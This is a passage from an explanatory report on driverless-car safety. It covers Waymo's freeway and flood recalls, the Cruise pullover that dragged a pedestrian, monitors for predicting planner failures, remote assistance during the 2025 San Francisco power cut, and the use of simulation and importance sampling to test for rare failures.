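On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered active roadworks. Waymo told NHTSA that in these events the cars had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the second explanation is right, a car might have detected the cones and still steered between them to get away from merging traffic. Elliot Slade, a passenger quoted in The Washington Times (2026), remembered the car "freaking out" as it approached a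 place where the lanes merged. His account fits a conflict between goals, but the ride might have felt the same to him if the car had misread the lanes.

Waymo's fix addressed both possible causes. The new software was better at recognising freeway roadworks and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might already be in a work zone, which helps even if the car has missed the closure. Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

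*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Waymo told NHTSA that none of these events caused a collision or an injury. On 5 November, three cars drove into the same closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder of a freeway to try to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

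California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said they had kept entering work zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The June update evidently did not fix the fault. The cars may have met layouts that the update did not cover, or the update may have only made the mistake rarer.

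Most people who commute by freeway will have driven through roadworks, and the closures in Phoenix were planned in advance. The arrangement of signs, cones, lanes and traffic varies, so these look more like familiar events in new combinations than events without precedent. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) covers cars that stopped for school buses, also an everyday sight, and then set off too early.

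### The pullover that followed a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. According to Cruise's account to NHTSA, quoted by James (2023) in *Cruise updates 950 robotaxis with new collision detection software*, the Cruise car stopped after the collision, then tried to pull over out of traffic, "pulling the individual forward".

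The car's collision detection subsystem had registered an impact, and the car was programmed to respond by pulling over. That is usually sensible after a minor bump with another vehicle, because a car standing in a live lane may cause a second crash. In this rare case it was dangerous, because a person was in the way. In a statement that NHTSA quotes, Cruise acknowledged that the fault could arise when the car had hit a pedestrian who was "low on the ground" in front of it. The car must therefore have either lacked the information that a person was there or failed to use it when choosing what to do next.

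Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur. It estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would have one every 5 to 50 weeks. The wide range shows how little Cruise could learn about such a rare event from its own data.

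Cruise's new software keeps the car where it is in such cases, and Cruise reported that it would have done so on 2 October. But staying put can also be the wrong response, as it was when stationary Waymo cars obstructed streets during a power cut in San Francisco.

### Keeping the cars away from the problem

In most of these cases, the company first limited where or when its cars could drive, and improved the driving itself later.

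| What went wrong | Events | Vehicles recalled | First measure | New driving software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates, 2022 to 2024 | 16 | 1,212 | The software update itself | Whole fleet by 26 December 2024 |
| Pullover after a collision, October 2023 | 1 | 950 | Cruise paused all driverless operation | Test fleet first; driverless fleet only before a return to service |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | 1 | 3,791 | Weather limits and map changes | Still in development in May 2026 |
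| Freeway roadworks, April and May 2026 | 13 | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving | Installed 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| Smoke at a fire, June 2026 | 1 | 105 | Extra measures to keep cars away from fires | Released 15 July 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | 11 | 4,488 | No freeway driving | Still in development in late November 2026 |
| Officer directing traffic, 2026 | At least 1 | 4,488 | The software update itself | Finished 6 November 2026 |

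Restricting where cars drive is much quicker than repairing their software. Waymo took nearly two years from the first collision that NHTSA cited to release the software that dealt with chains and gates, but it restricted driving near possible floods on the day the car was swept away. The effect of a restriction is also easier to predict than the effect of retraining, because a car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane.

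Waymo's flood recall covered its driving system as it stood before the operational changes of 20 April. Those changes altered when and where the cars could operate, but did not make them any better at deciding whether to drive into water. The same driving software therefore counted as defective before that date and as having an interim remedy afterwards. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy. Waymo does not seem to have done so by early December.

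Restrictions like this depend on predicting where the hazard will be. A company can use forecasts and maps to identify low-lying roads that may flood in a storm, but not to predict that a burst water main will flood a street. Zoox can route its cars away from a fire only once it knows about the fire. A restriction can also move the risk elsewhere. When Waymo stopped using freeways, its passengers crossing the city had to take ordinary streets, which have more cyclists, pedestrians and junctions.

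The repeated incidents on freeways are still a reason to take restrictions seriously. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market, although the order applied only in California. Eleven new incidents had occurred after a software fix, so Waymo had little reason to assume that its cars would do better on freeways in Phoenix.

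### Seven cars on one day

Twelve of the thirteen freeway events that Waymo listed for April and May happened on two days. This is unlikely to be chance. Every car in the fleet runs the same release or a closely related one, usually with the same maps, so if one car misreads a closure, the next car to arrive will probably misread it too.

Suppose seven cars approach a badly marked closure, and each has a 1 per cent chance of driving into it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all seven do so is

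0.01⁷ = 0.00000000000001

or one in 100 trillion. Now suppose that the cars are exactly alike and see exactly the same scene. Either all of them get it right or all of them get it wrong, and the chance that all seven drive in is 1 in 100. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, at 0.07 per group of seven cars. A safety record that reports only averages would not distinguish them, but the workers behind the cones would notice the difference.

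Mistakes in a real fleet are partly correlated. Two cars with identical software reach the closure in different lanes, at different speeds and with different vehicles around them, so one may handle it correctly when the other doesn't. Waymo's report doesn't include how many cars passed the Bay Area roadworks correctly on 18 May, or whether all seven went wrong at the same spot. Human mistakes can be correlated too, since a confusing row of cones can mislead several drivers in an evening. But Waymo cars in Phoenix and San Francisco may be far more alike than human drivers in those cities, because every weight in their networks may be identical.

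Shared software also explains why one event can lead to the recall of thousands of vehicles. When a car maker recalls a model because of bad welds, perhaps 3 per cent of the cars have the defect. In all five of the main driverless-car recalls, including those involving chains and smoke, the companies put the figure at 100 per cent. Every car had the software that failed and could be expected to do the same thing in the same situation, though it wouldn't necessarily fail every time.

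This also has a benefit, because one car's mistake reveals a fault in all of them, and the company can restrict or update the whole fleet within days. No one can do that for human drivers who misread a closure. But an undiscovered fault is also present in every car, and a storm or a large set of roadworks may trigger it in many of them in one night.

### What the counts leave out

Recall reports don't give the number of times that cars met the same kind of situation and handled it well. Waymo listed 13 freeway events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts alone don't show how much the June update helped. If, for example, the cars met 1,300 closures in the spring and 11,000 in the autumn, the failure rate would have fallen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If they met only 1,100 in the autumn, the rate would not have changed. Waymo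 also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, which makes the two periods even harder to compare.

The counts are even less informative because cars running the same software can fail for the same reason. Seven failures on one day may amount to a single observation if all seven cars failed because the software could not handle a certain arrangement of cones. The lists may also be incomplete, since Waymo based its May restrictions on the events it described "and other events", which it did not describe.

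The number of vehicles in a recall is almost useless for judging how serious the fault is. Waymo recalled 36 times as many vehicles over the flood as Zoox did over the smoke because its fleet was larger, and each recall followed a single event. The number of recalls is also an unfair way to compare companies, because a company that reports every odd event will have a longer list than one that waits for the regulator to ask. Zoox filed a recall after one event in which nobody was hurt. Waymo decided to recall its software for chains and gates in May 2025, more than four months after every car had received the fix, citing its regulatory reporting obligations.

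The only rate given in these cases is Cruise's figure of one event per 10 million to 100 million miles. It depends on both how often a pedestrian ends up on the ground in front of a car and how often the car would then pull over. A city with fewer such accidents would have a lower rate even if the software were no better. A fleet could also have every fault described here and still crash less often overall than human drivers. Waymo says its fleet crashes less often than they do.

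## Can a car recognise a situation it cannot handle, and what can it do then?

Restrictions on where cars drive help only with hazards that a company can predict. For other hazards, the car's software has to detect that something is wrong early enough for the car to act.

Checking that the car is inside its operational design domain is not enough, as the ball example showed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. To flag that sign as unfamiliar, the software has to compare it with the training distribution. A network may also fail to learn to read a sign that was in its training data, and a check for unfamiliar inputs could easily miss this.

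### Measuring unfamiliarity

An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Ullrich and colleagues describe this as a way to keep checking the assumptions implicit in a system's training data while the system is in use.

The simplest score is the network's confidence. A network that classifies objects gives each category a number, and the numbers add up to 1. If the highest is only 0.4, the object may be something new. But the numbers only compare the known categories with one another, so a horse may score 0.97 for "cyclist" because it looks even less like a car, a pedestrian or a traffic cone.

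Another score is distance in feature space. Features are the numbers a network computes between the image and the output. Engineers record the features of the training images, and the detector measures how far the features of a new image lie from them. This fails when training did not require the network to represent the difference that matters. If the network treats a ball like a carrier bag, the two may have almost the same features.

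Engineers can also train several networks on the same data, from different random starting weights, and measure how much their outputs differ. Networks that plan similar paths in familiar traffic can plan very different ones in an unfamiliar situation, so a large difference suggests the car may be in a situation it cannot handle. This takes several times the computing power of a single network, and the networks may all give the same wrong answer if they learned the same shortcut.

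A detector can also use a network that rebuilds the current image from a compressed version, or one that forecasts the next few moments. A large error suggests the scene is unlike the training data. *DRARL* (2025) uses forecasts to work out why a human took over from the software. For each nearby road user, a model generates 1,000 possible futures, and the method flags the case if what happened had a probability below 0.01 per cent. It identified 92.5 per cent of 2,400 frames correctly in one test and 94.7 per cent of 600 in another. But an event with a probability of 0.01 per cent has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, so the result depends heavily on the curve the method fits to the samples. The method also explains takeovers after they happen, which is easier than giving a warning during the drive.

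### Unfamiliarity and error

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether monitors could predict the mistakes of VAD, an end-to-end planner, on 5,119 frames of recorded driving from nuScenes. They counted a plan as a failure if it strayed an average of more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided. By this definition, 31 per cent of the plans failed. They also tried two physical definitions of failure, passing within a metre of another road user and touching the edge of the road.

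The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor would have an AUROC of 1.

| What the monitor used | Stray path or collision | Within a metre of a road user | Touching the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the camera features | 0.500 | – | – |
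| Unfamiliarity of the features in a view from above | 0.526 | – | – |
| The planner's internal features, with training on past failures | 0.844 | 0.705 | 0.780 |
| The car's motion, route command and planned path, with training on past failures | 0.900 | 0.703 | 0.818 |

The unfamiliarity scores were almost useless. This isn't very surprising, because the test frames came from the same collection as the training data, so few can have been truly new. VAD made most of its mistakes in ordinary scenes, which shows that a planner can go wrong often without meeting anything unfamiliar. The result doesn't show whether such scores would miss a flood. On another task, mapping the lanes around the car, the best unfamiliarity score reached 0.729.

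The monitors trained on past failures did much better, and the best of them needed no access to the planner's internals. But some of this success came from recognising difficult kinds of driving. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as heading in the wrong direction, predicting it from the route command alone scored 0.795, because turns go wrong more often than straight driving. Flagging every turn is of little use, since cars have to turn, and on strongly curved paths every monitor performed close to chance. A monitor trained on past failures may also miss new kinds of failure, because they fall outside its training data.

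A monitor that only checks whether the car has detected the objects around it would miss most collisions in one set of simulated crash tests. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that a planner called DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user in 95.9 per cent of its collisions, and another planner, SparseDrive, in 95.8 per cent. The test for detection was lenient, as the planner only had to pick up the other road user at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. But with a stricter threshold of 70 per cent, the figure for DiffusionDrive was still 89.3 per cent.

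### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Even a good detector runs into trouble when the situations it looks for are rare. Suppose that one decision in 10,000 is truly beyond the system, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of these while raising a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. In a million decisions:

- 100 are beyond the system, and the detector catches 95 of them
- 999,900 are not, and the detector raises a false alarm on 9,999 of them

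9,999 / 95 ≈ 105

The detector raises about 105 false alarms for each true one. A car that made ten decisions a second would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average, though these alarms would tend to come in bursts because successive images are alike. To make true and false alarms equally common, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent without missing more real cases.

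AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare failures are. The events that Advani and colleagues' monitors had to detect occurred in nearly a third of frames. *BATON* (2026) instead used recordings of everyday driving to test how well models could predict when a driver would take over from the car's driver assistance. With false alarms fixed at one per hour, the best model caught only 28 per cent of takeovers, with a median warning of three seconds, the longest that the test allowed. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to failures, so a monitor for failures alone might do better or worse.

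*SRP* (2026), which tests monitors on three driving models, counts a warning only if it comes before the collision or other failure. Otherwise, an alarm during the crash would improve a monitor's score despite coming too late to help.

With 105 false alarms for each true one, a response is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm in one real case than it causes in 105 false alarms. Slowing slightly may meet this condition, but stopping in a freeway lane almost certainly doesn't.

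### What a guarantee requires

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a margin with a guarantee. Suppose a program forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers run it on 999 scenes that they kept out of training and measure how far each forecast was from the pedestrian's true position. They take the 950th smallest error, say 1.2 metres. The car then treats everything within 1.2 metres of each forecast position as occupied.

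The method guarantees that the circle will contain the pedestrian at least 95 per cent of the time, provided the new scene comes from the same source as the 999 calibration scenes. The new scene's error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 errors, so the chance that it is among the smallest 950 is 950/1,000. This holds however the forecasting program works, which is why the method suits neural networks.

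But the method does need the new scene to resemble the calibration scenes. If engineers collected those at midday and the car is now passing a school at closing time, children may run where adults would have walked. The new forecast error is then more likely to be larger than most of the calibration errors, and the circle may contain the pedestrian much less than 95 per cent of the time. Some versions of the method correct for a known change in conditions, but engineers will not have measured the change in an unexpected situation. A new software release also changes the forecasts, so the engineers have to measure the errors again.

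The guarantee is also an average across all scenes. If running children appear in 4 per cent of scenes and the circle misses every one of them, the program can still reach 95 per cent overall, as long as the circle misses only about 1 per cent of everyone else.

Engineers can use the same method to set the threshold of an out-of-distribution detector so that no more than 1 per cent of familiar scenes cause an alarm. But the method does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of unfamiliar scenes.

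That gap is hard to close. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in general, an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can't come arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every possible set of unfamiliar inputs, however many examples it gets. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. A photograph of a shiny road could show rain on tarmac or the edge of a flood, and the detector can't learn from the training examples alone how to treat it. Even without such overlap, learning can fail when the variety of possible inputs is unlimited but the detector's capacity is not.

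These results have exceptions. Detection is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, there are only finitely many possible inputs, and the detector is flexible enough to draw any boundary between the two groups. It is also learnable if only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible and a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on familiar and unfamiliar inputs at once. Neither exception helps much in driving. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but that is still vastly more than any fleet could record. The theorems don't rule out a good flood detector, but they imply that engineers have to build in some assumption about what floods look like, and the detector will work only as well as that assumption holds.

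### Overruling the planner

A car can sometimes avoid a crash without recognising that a situation is strange. A runtime checker is a separate program that examines each planned path and can block a bad one, whatever caused it. Advani and colleagues cite two research systems of this general kind. Argus monitors planned paths and intervenes when it finds a hazard, while REDOUBT checks for unfamiliar inputs and for uncertainty in the planner's output.

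A simple checker might use the distance that the car needs to stop:

stopping distance = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the braking rate. At 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 19 metres. If a van is standing in the lane and the planner keeps going, the checker has to brake before the gap falls to 19 metres. It doesn't matter whether the planner was copying its recent speed or following a car that wasn't there.

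Such a checker suits planners that detect a hazard and still drive into it, as DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive mostly did. But if it uses the planner's own list of objects, it will miss whatever the planner missed. A checker that works directly from lidar distances, for example, would be partly independent of the planner. The checker's rules also depend on assumptions, such as how hard the car can brake. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 34 metres to stop, and a checker that still assumes 19 will act too late. In the case of the ball, the lane will be clear by the time the car arrives, so the checker would approve the path even though a child may be about to follow the ball.

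Slowing down helps with many different hazards. At 15 miles per hour the same car can stop in 6 metres on a dry road, less than a third of the distance it needs at 30. Slowing unnecessarily does little harm, so the software can slow the car even when most alarms are false. But slowing isn't always enough. The Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for the flood but still drove into the water.

### Pulling over

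If the car can't safely continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that a truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered its request for help. Zoox said its cars can also pull over without a connection to its staff.

To pull over, however, the car still has to find a place, check that it is empty and drive there through traffic. If smoke has blocked the sensors' view, or the software has misread the lanes, the problem that made the car stop may also make it choose a bad place. The software may not detect that pulling over is dangerous, as when the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

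A car that stops where it is avoids this manoeuvre but stays in the way. Stopping may do no harm on an empty residential street, but it risks a second crash in a freeway lane and may block an ambulance on a narrow street. What counts as "minimal risk" therefore depends on what is around the car and on how many other cars have stopped too.

### Asking a person

Remote assistance is meant to get a car moving again, or to settle a question before the car has to stop. Waymo describes the process in *Advice, not control* (2026) and in its letter to Markey. When the software detects an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and a dispatch system assigns it to an available agent trained for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and its software decides whether to use the advice. According to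 Waymo, the answer usually takes seconds, and in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the question before the agent replies.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half worked in the Philippines. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. The agent then takes seconds to look and reply, so agents could not prevent an imminent collision even if the signal were instant. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Markey, treats signal delays as a serious risk, but the greater danger is that the agent gives a wrong answer and the car accepts it, as happened with a school bus in Austin.

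Some companies let remote staff do more than give advice. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but in February it said it had used the tool only in training.

Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because most requests need no answer. That may be true on an ordinary day, but the number matters a great deal when many cars need an answer at once.

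### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. In some cases, the car first sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it should go, and waits for the answer. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these requests during early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller outages.

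According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to agents began to rise far above normal. Agents took longer to reply, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and told the cars to park or return to their depots.

Such a queue can form quickly. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per answer, and can together handle 140 requests a minute. Few cars wait long at 130 requests a minute, but at 150 the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than two minutes for an agent. The real rates are not public, but a backlog grows whenever demand stays above capacity.

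A company can share a small number of agents among thousands of cars only if the cars need help at different times. During the power cut, hundreds of cars with nearly the same software had the same problem within a few hours. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, points out that some of the stalled cars were also blocking one another. An agent who handles each car separately may tell one to proceed when another has to move first.

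Waymo's 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of nearly two each. By the regulator's definition, these were stops in which the car could not proceed without outside help, yet more than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself. Later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrongly reported more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says that the total includes cars held up in ordinary congestion, so some of the stops had nothing to do with traffic lights.

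Waymo also says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is good evidence that the software could handle them, but comparing that number with the 1,593 stops doesn't give a failure rate. Some cars may have waited several minutes and then crossed, which would put them in both counts.

The stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews and public transport. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reports involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm came across a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car fully blocked a street near an active fire. In seven of the reports, Waymo cars blocked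 public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The firefighters' encounter at 2:20 pm came well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't explain every case. Waymo knows of two instances in which emergency workers had to move cars themselves. The city recorded at least four and considers that an undercount, because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records.

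Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars remained on the streets because they still had to park or drive across the city to a depot. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks, which remote assistance depends on. Waymo blames the number of requests, but in an earthquake a fleet might well lose its connection altogether.

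At a conference with the regulator on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed the number of stops. The city also wants the location and duration of each stop for planning, but still doesn't have them.

Waymo made two main technical changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act before a backlog forms. Staff can also mark a region as having no power, so cars there send fewer requests. The marking gives each car information it can't get from its own cameras. A single traffic light that appears dark could be a fault in the car's perception, so it is sensible for the car to ask a person, but if the power is out across the district, the light is almost certainly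 dark.

At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not say how many people it had added. It would not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software either.

### Stuck again

The changes dealt with dark traffic lights, but other events can also stop many cars at once. Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Some of the cars idled until their batteries ran out and then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). A car that stops safely with a nearly empty battery may not be able to move later, even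 if a remote agent answers immediately.

Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm on 18 November, after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). If the cars stopped because they had detected the water, they avoided the mistake of the car in San Antonio but blocked traffic instead. Making the software more cautious about water will put fewer cars into floods but leave more of them standing in the street. To reduce both problems, the software has to get better at judging which water a car can cross.

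## How can rare events be tested without waiting for them to happen?

Engineers can stage a rare event on a test track or in a simulation. A company that has retrained its software to judge floodwater can test it this way instead of sending the cars out and waiting for a storm, which would be slow and would put people at risk if the software still got it wrong. But engineers can only stage events they have thought of, so they also need ways to search for unexpected failures and to estimate how much they have not yet discovered.

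The usual framework is the international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a car driving into the water even though its cameras work and its code runs as written. It applies to driver assistance and automated driving systems, and to remote assistance when a wrong answer could create a hazard. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four areas into which the standard sorts situations. The examples in this table are illustrations.

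| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: following a car on a dry road | Area 2: a pedestrian steps out from behind a van |
| Unknown | Area 4: a new type of street sculpture, which the car correctly ignores | Area 3: hundreds of cars ask for help at dark traffic lights at once |

We can only give examples of unknown situations in hindsight. Before the San Francisco power cut, Waymo knew about dark traffic lights but had evidently not prepared for so many requests at once.

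The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Discovering a hazard moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful fix moves it to Area 1. ISO 21448 also requires a company to show that the remaining risk from hazards still in Area 3 "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence", as quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The company therefore has to estimate the risk from situations that it cannot list. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods as examples of the methods that the standard recommends for this, and both involve a lot of waiting.

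### A pedestrian behind a van

Known hazards are easier to test. Betschinske and colleagues describe three levels of detail for a test scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van into the car's path". A logical scenario lists what can vary and the range for each. A concrete scenario has one value for each, so a simulator can run it.

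| What varies | Range | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed on approach | 15 to 30 mph | 30 mph |
| Distance at which the pedestrian comes into view | 5 to 40 metres | 20 metres |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0.5 to 3 metres per second | 1.5 metres per second |
| Light | Day, dusk or night | Dusk |

In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what its sensors detect next. The simulator produces the camera and lidar data for one moment, the driving software responds, and the simulator calculates where the car and any pedestrians will be a tenth of a second later. It then produces the data for that moment, and the cycle repeats. A recorded drive doesn't change in response to the software, so however hard the software brakes, a van in the recording still gets closer as quickly as it did in the original drive.

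With the braking figures used earlier, a car at 30 mph needs 19 metres to stop, so it passes the concrete scenario above with a metre to spare. If the pedestrian came into view at 15 metres, the car would hit them at about 15 mph. But a car that had already slowed to 20 mph because of the van would need only 9 metres and would stop in time. The test therefore has to start well before the pedestrian appears, or it will miss the benefit of slowing early. The pedestrian's timing also matters, because if they always step out five seconds into the test, a slow car may arrive after they have crossed and pass the test without having to avoid them.

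The test also needs a pass criterion. Requiring only that the car not hit the pedestrian is too weak, because a car that never moved would pass. So would a car that braked violently beside every van, although the driver behind might then run into it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such secondary collisions in its definition of unsafe behaviour. A better criterion might be that the car hits nobody, does not cause a collision behind it and reaches its destination. This is too strict when the pedestrian appears 5 metres ahead of a car at 30 mph, since no driver could stop in time. In that case, engineers could require that the impact be no faster than it would be with a careful human driver.

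*When and How Severely* (2026) tested how much sensor noise a driving model could tolerate in six scenarios and found that a single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them.

The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly with the number of parameters. Four parameters with ten values each give 10,000 combinations, and eight give 100 million. Engineers can test fewer values if the car's behaviour changes smoothly between them, but Betschinske and colleagues report that it does not do so in general. A learned planner might brake for a pedestrian at 20 metres and at 24, but not at 22. Testing a real car with a dummy pedestrian on a track avoids the errors of simulation, but it is slow and expensive, and the track's surroundings are much simpler than those on a real street.

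A car's failure rate in these tests depends on which scenarios the engineers chose, and they probably chose difficult ones. A car that fails 1 per cent of the tests will therefore not hit 1 per cent of the pedestrians it meets on real roads. To estimate how often it would fail there, the engineers also have to know how often each scenario occurs.

### Making rare crashes common

Suppose a pedestrian steps out once in every 10,000 times a car passes a parked van, and the car hits one in 100 of those pedestrians. The chance of a collision on any one pass is then one in a million.

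Engineers who didn't know this figure could simulate ordinary passes, with pedestrians stepping out as rarely as they do in reality, and count the collisions. If the true probability is P, then n runs produce about nP collisions, and random variation changes that count by about √(nP) either way. The relative error is therefore roughly

√(nP) / nP = 1 / √(nP)

To estimate the probability of a collision with an error of 10 per cent, the engineers need about 100 collisions (nP = 100). If one run in a million ends in a collision, that takes about 100 million runs, and nearly all of them have no pedestrian.

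Importance sampling is a way to simulate the interesting cases more often and then correct for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of a scenario x on real roads, and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Each failure counts with a weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

A scenario that is ten times as common in the simulator as on the road counts for a tenth. To estimate the true probability, engineers add up the weights of all the failed runs and divide by the number of runs. This gives the right answer on average because q cancels out. With fail(x) equal to 1 if the car fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't, the average is

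Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × fail(x) = Σ p(x) × fail(x)

and the right-hand side is the true probability of failure.

In the example, the engineers could make a pedestrian step out on every simulated pass. This is 10,000 times as often as in reality, so each collision has a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 runs, the car hits about 100 pedestrians, and the estimate is

100 × (1 / 10,000) / 10,000 = 1 / 1,000,000

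The estimate again rests on about 100 collisions, so its error is still about 10 per cent, but it took 10,000 runs instead of 100 million. This works so well because every collision has the same weight. If the weights vary a lot, a few collisions with large weights dominate the sum and the engineers need more runs.

### The crash that the sampler never tries

The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero for every scenario in which the car can fail. Suppose the car has a second fault: once in 100,000 passes, with no pedestrian present, it mistakes the van's shadow for an obstacle and swerves into oncoming traffic. The true probability of a collision is now about 11 in a million. But the engineers' simulator always includes a pedestrian, so it never produces this crash. Their estimate is still one in a million, with a calculated error of 10 per cent, and they can't tell from the results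 that a type of crash is missing.

Running half of the simulations with pedestrians as rare as they are in reality satisfies the condition and makes the method right on average, but the engineers get only one estimate, and it will probably be far too low. The 5,000 ordinary runs have only about a 5 per cent chance of including even one swerve. If none occurs, the estimate is still about one in a million. If one does, it counts so heavily that the estimate jumps to about 200 in a million.

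Importance sampling therefore works well for measuring how often suspected failures happen. It can measure unsuspected failures only if something leads the simulator to them.

### Traffic that looks for trouble

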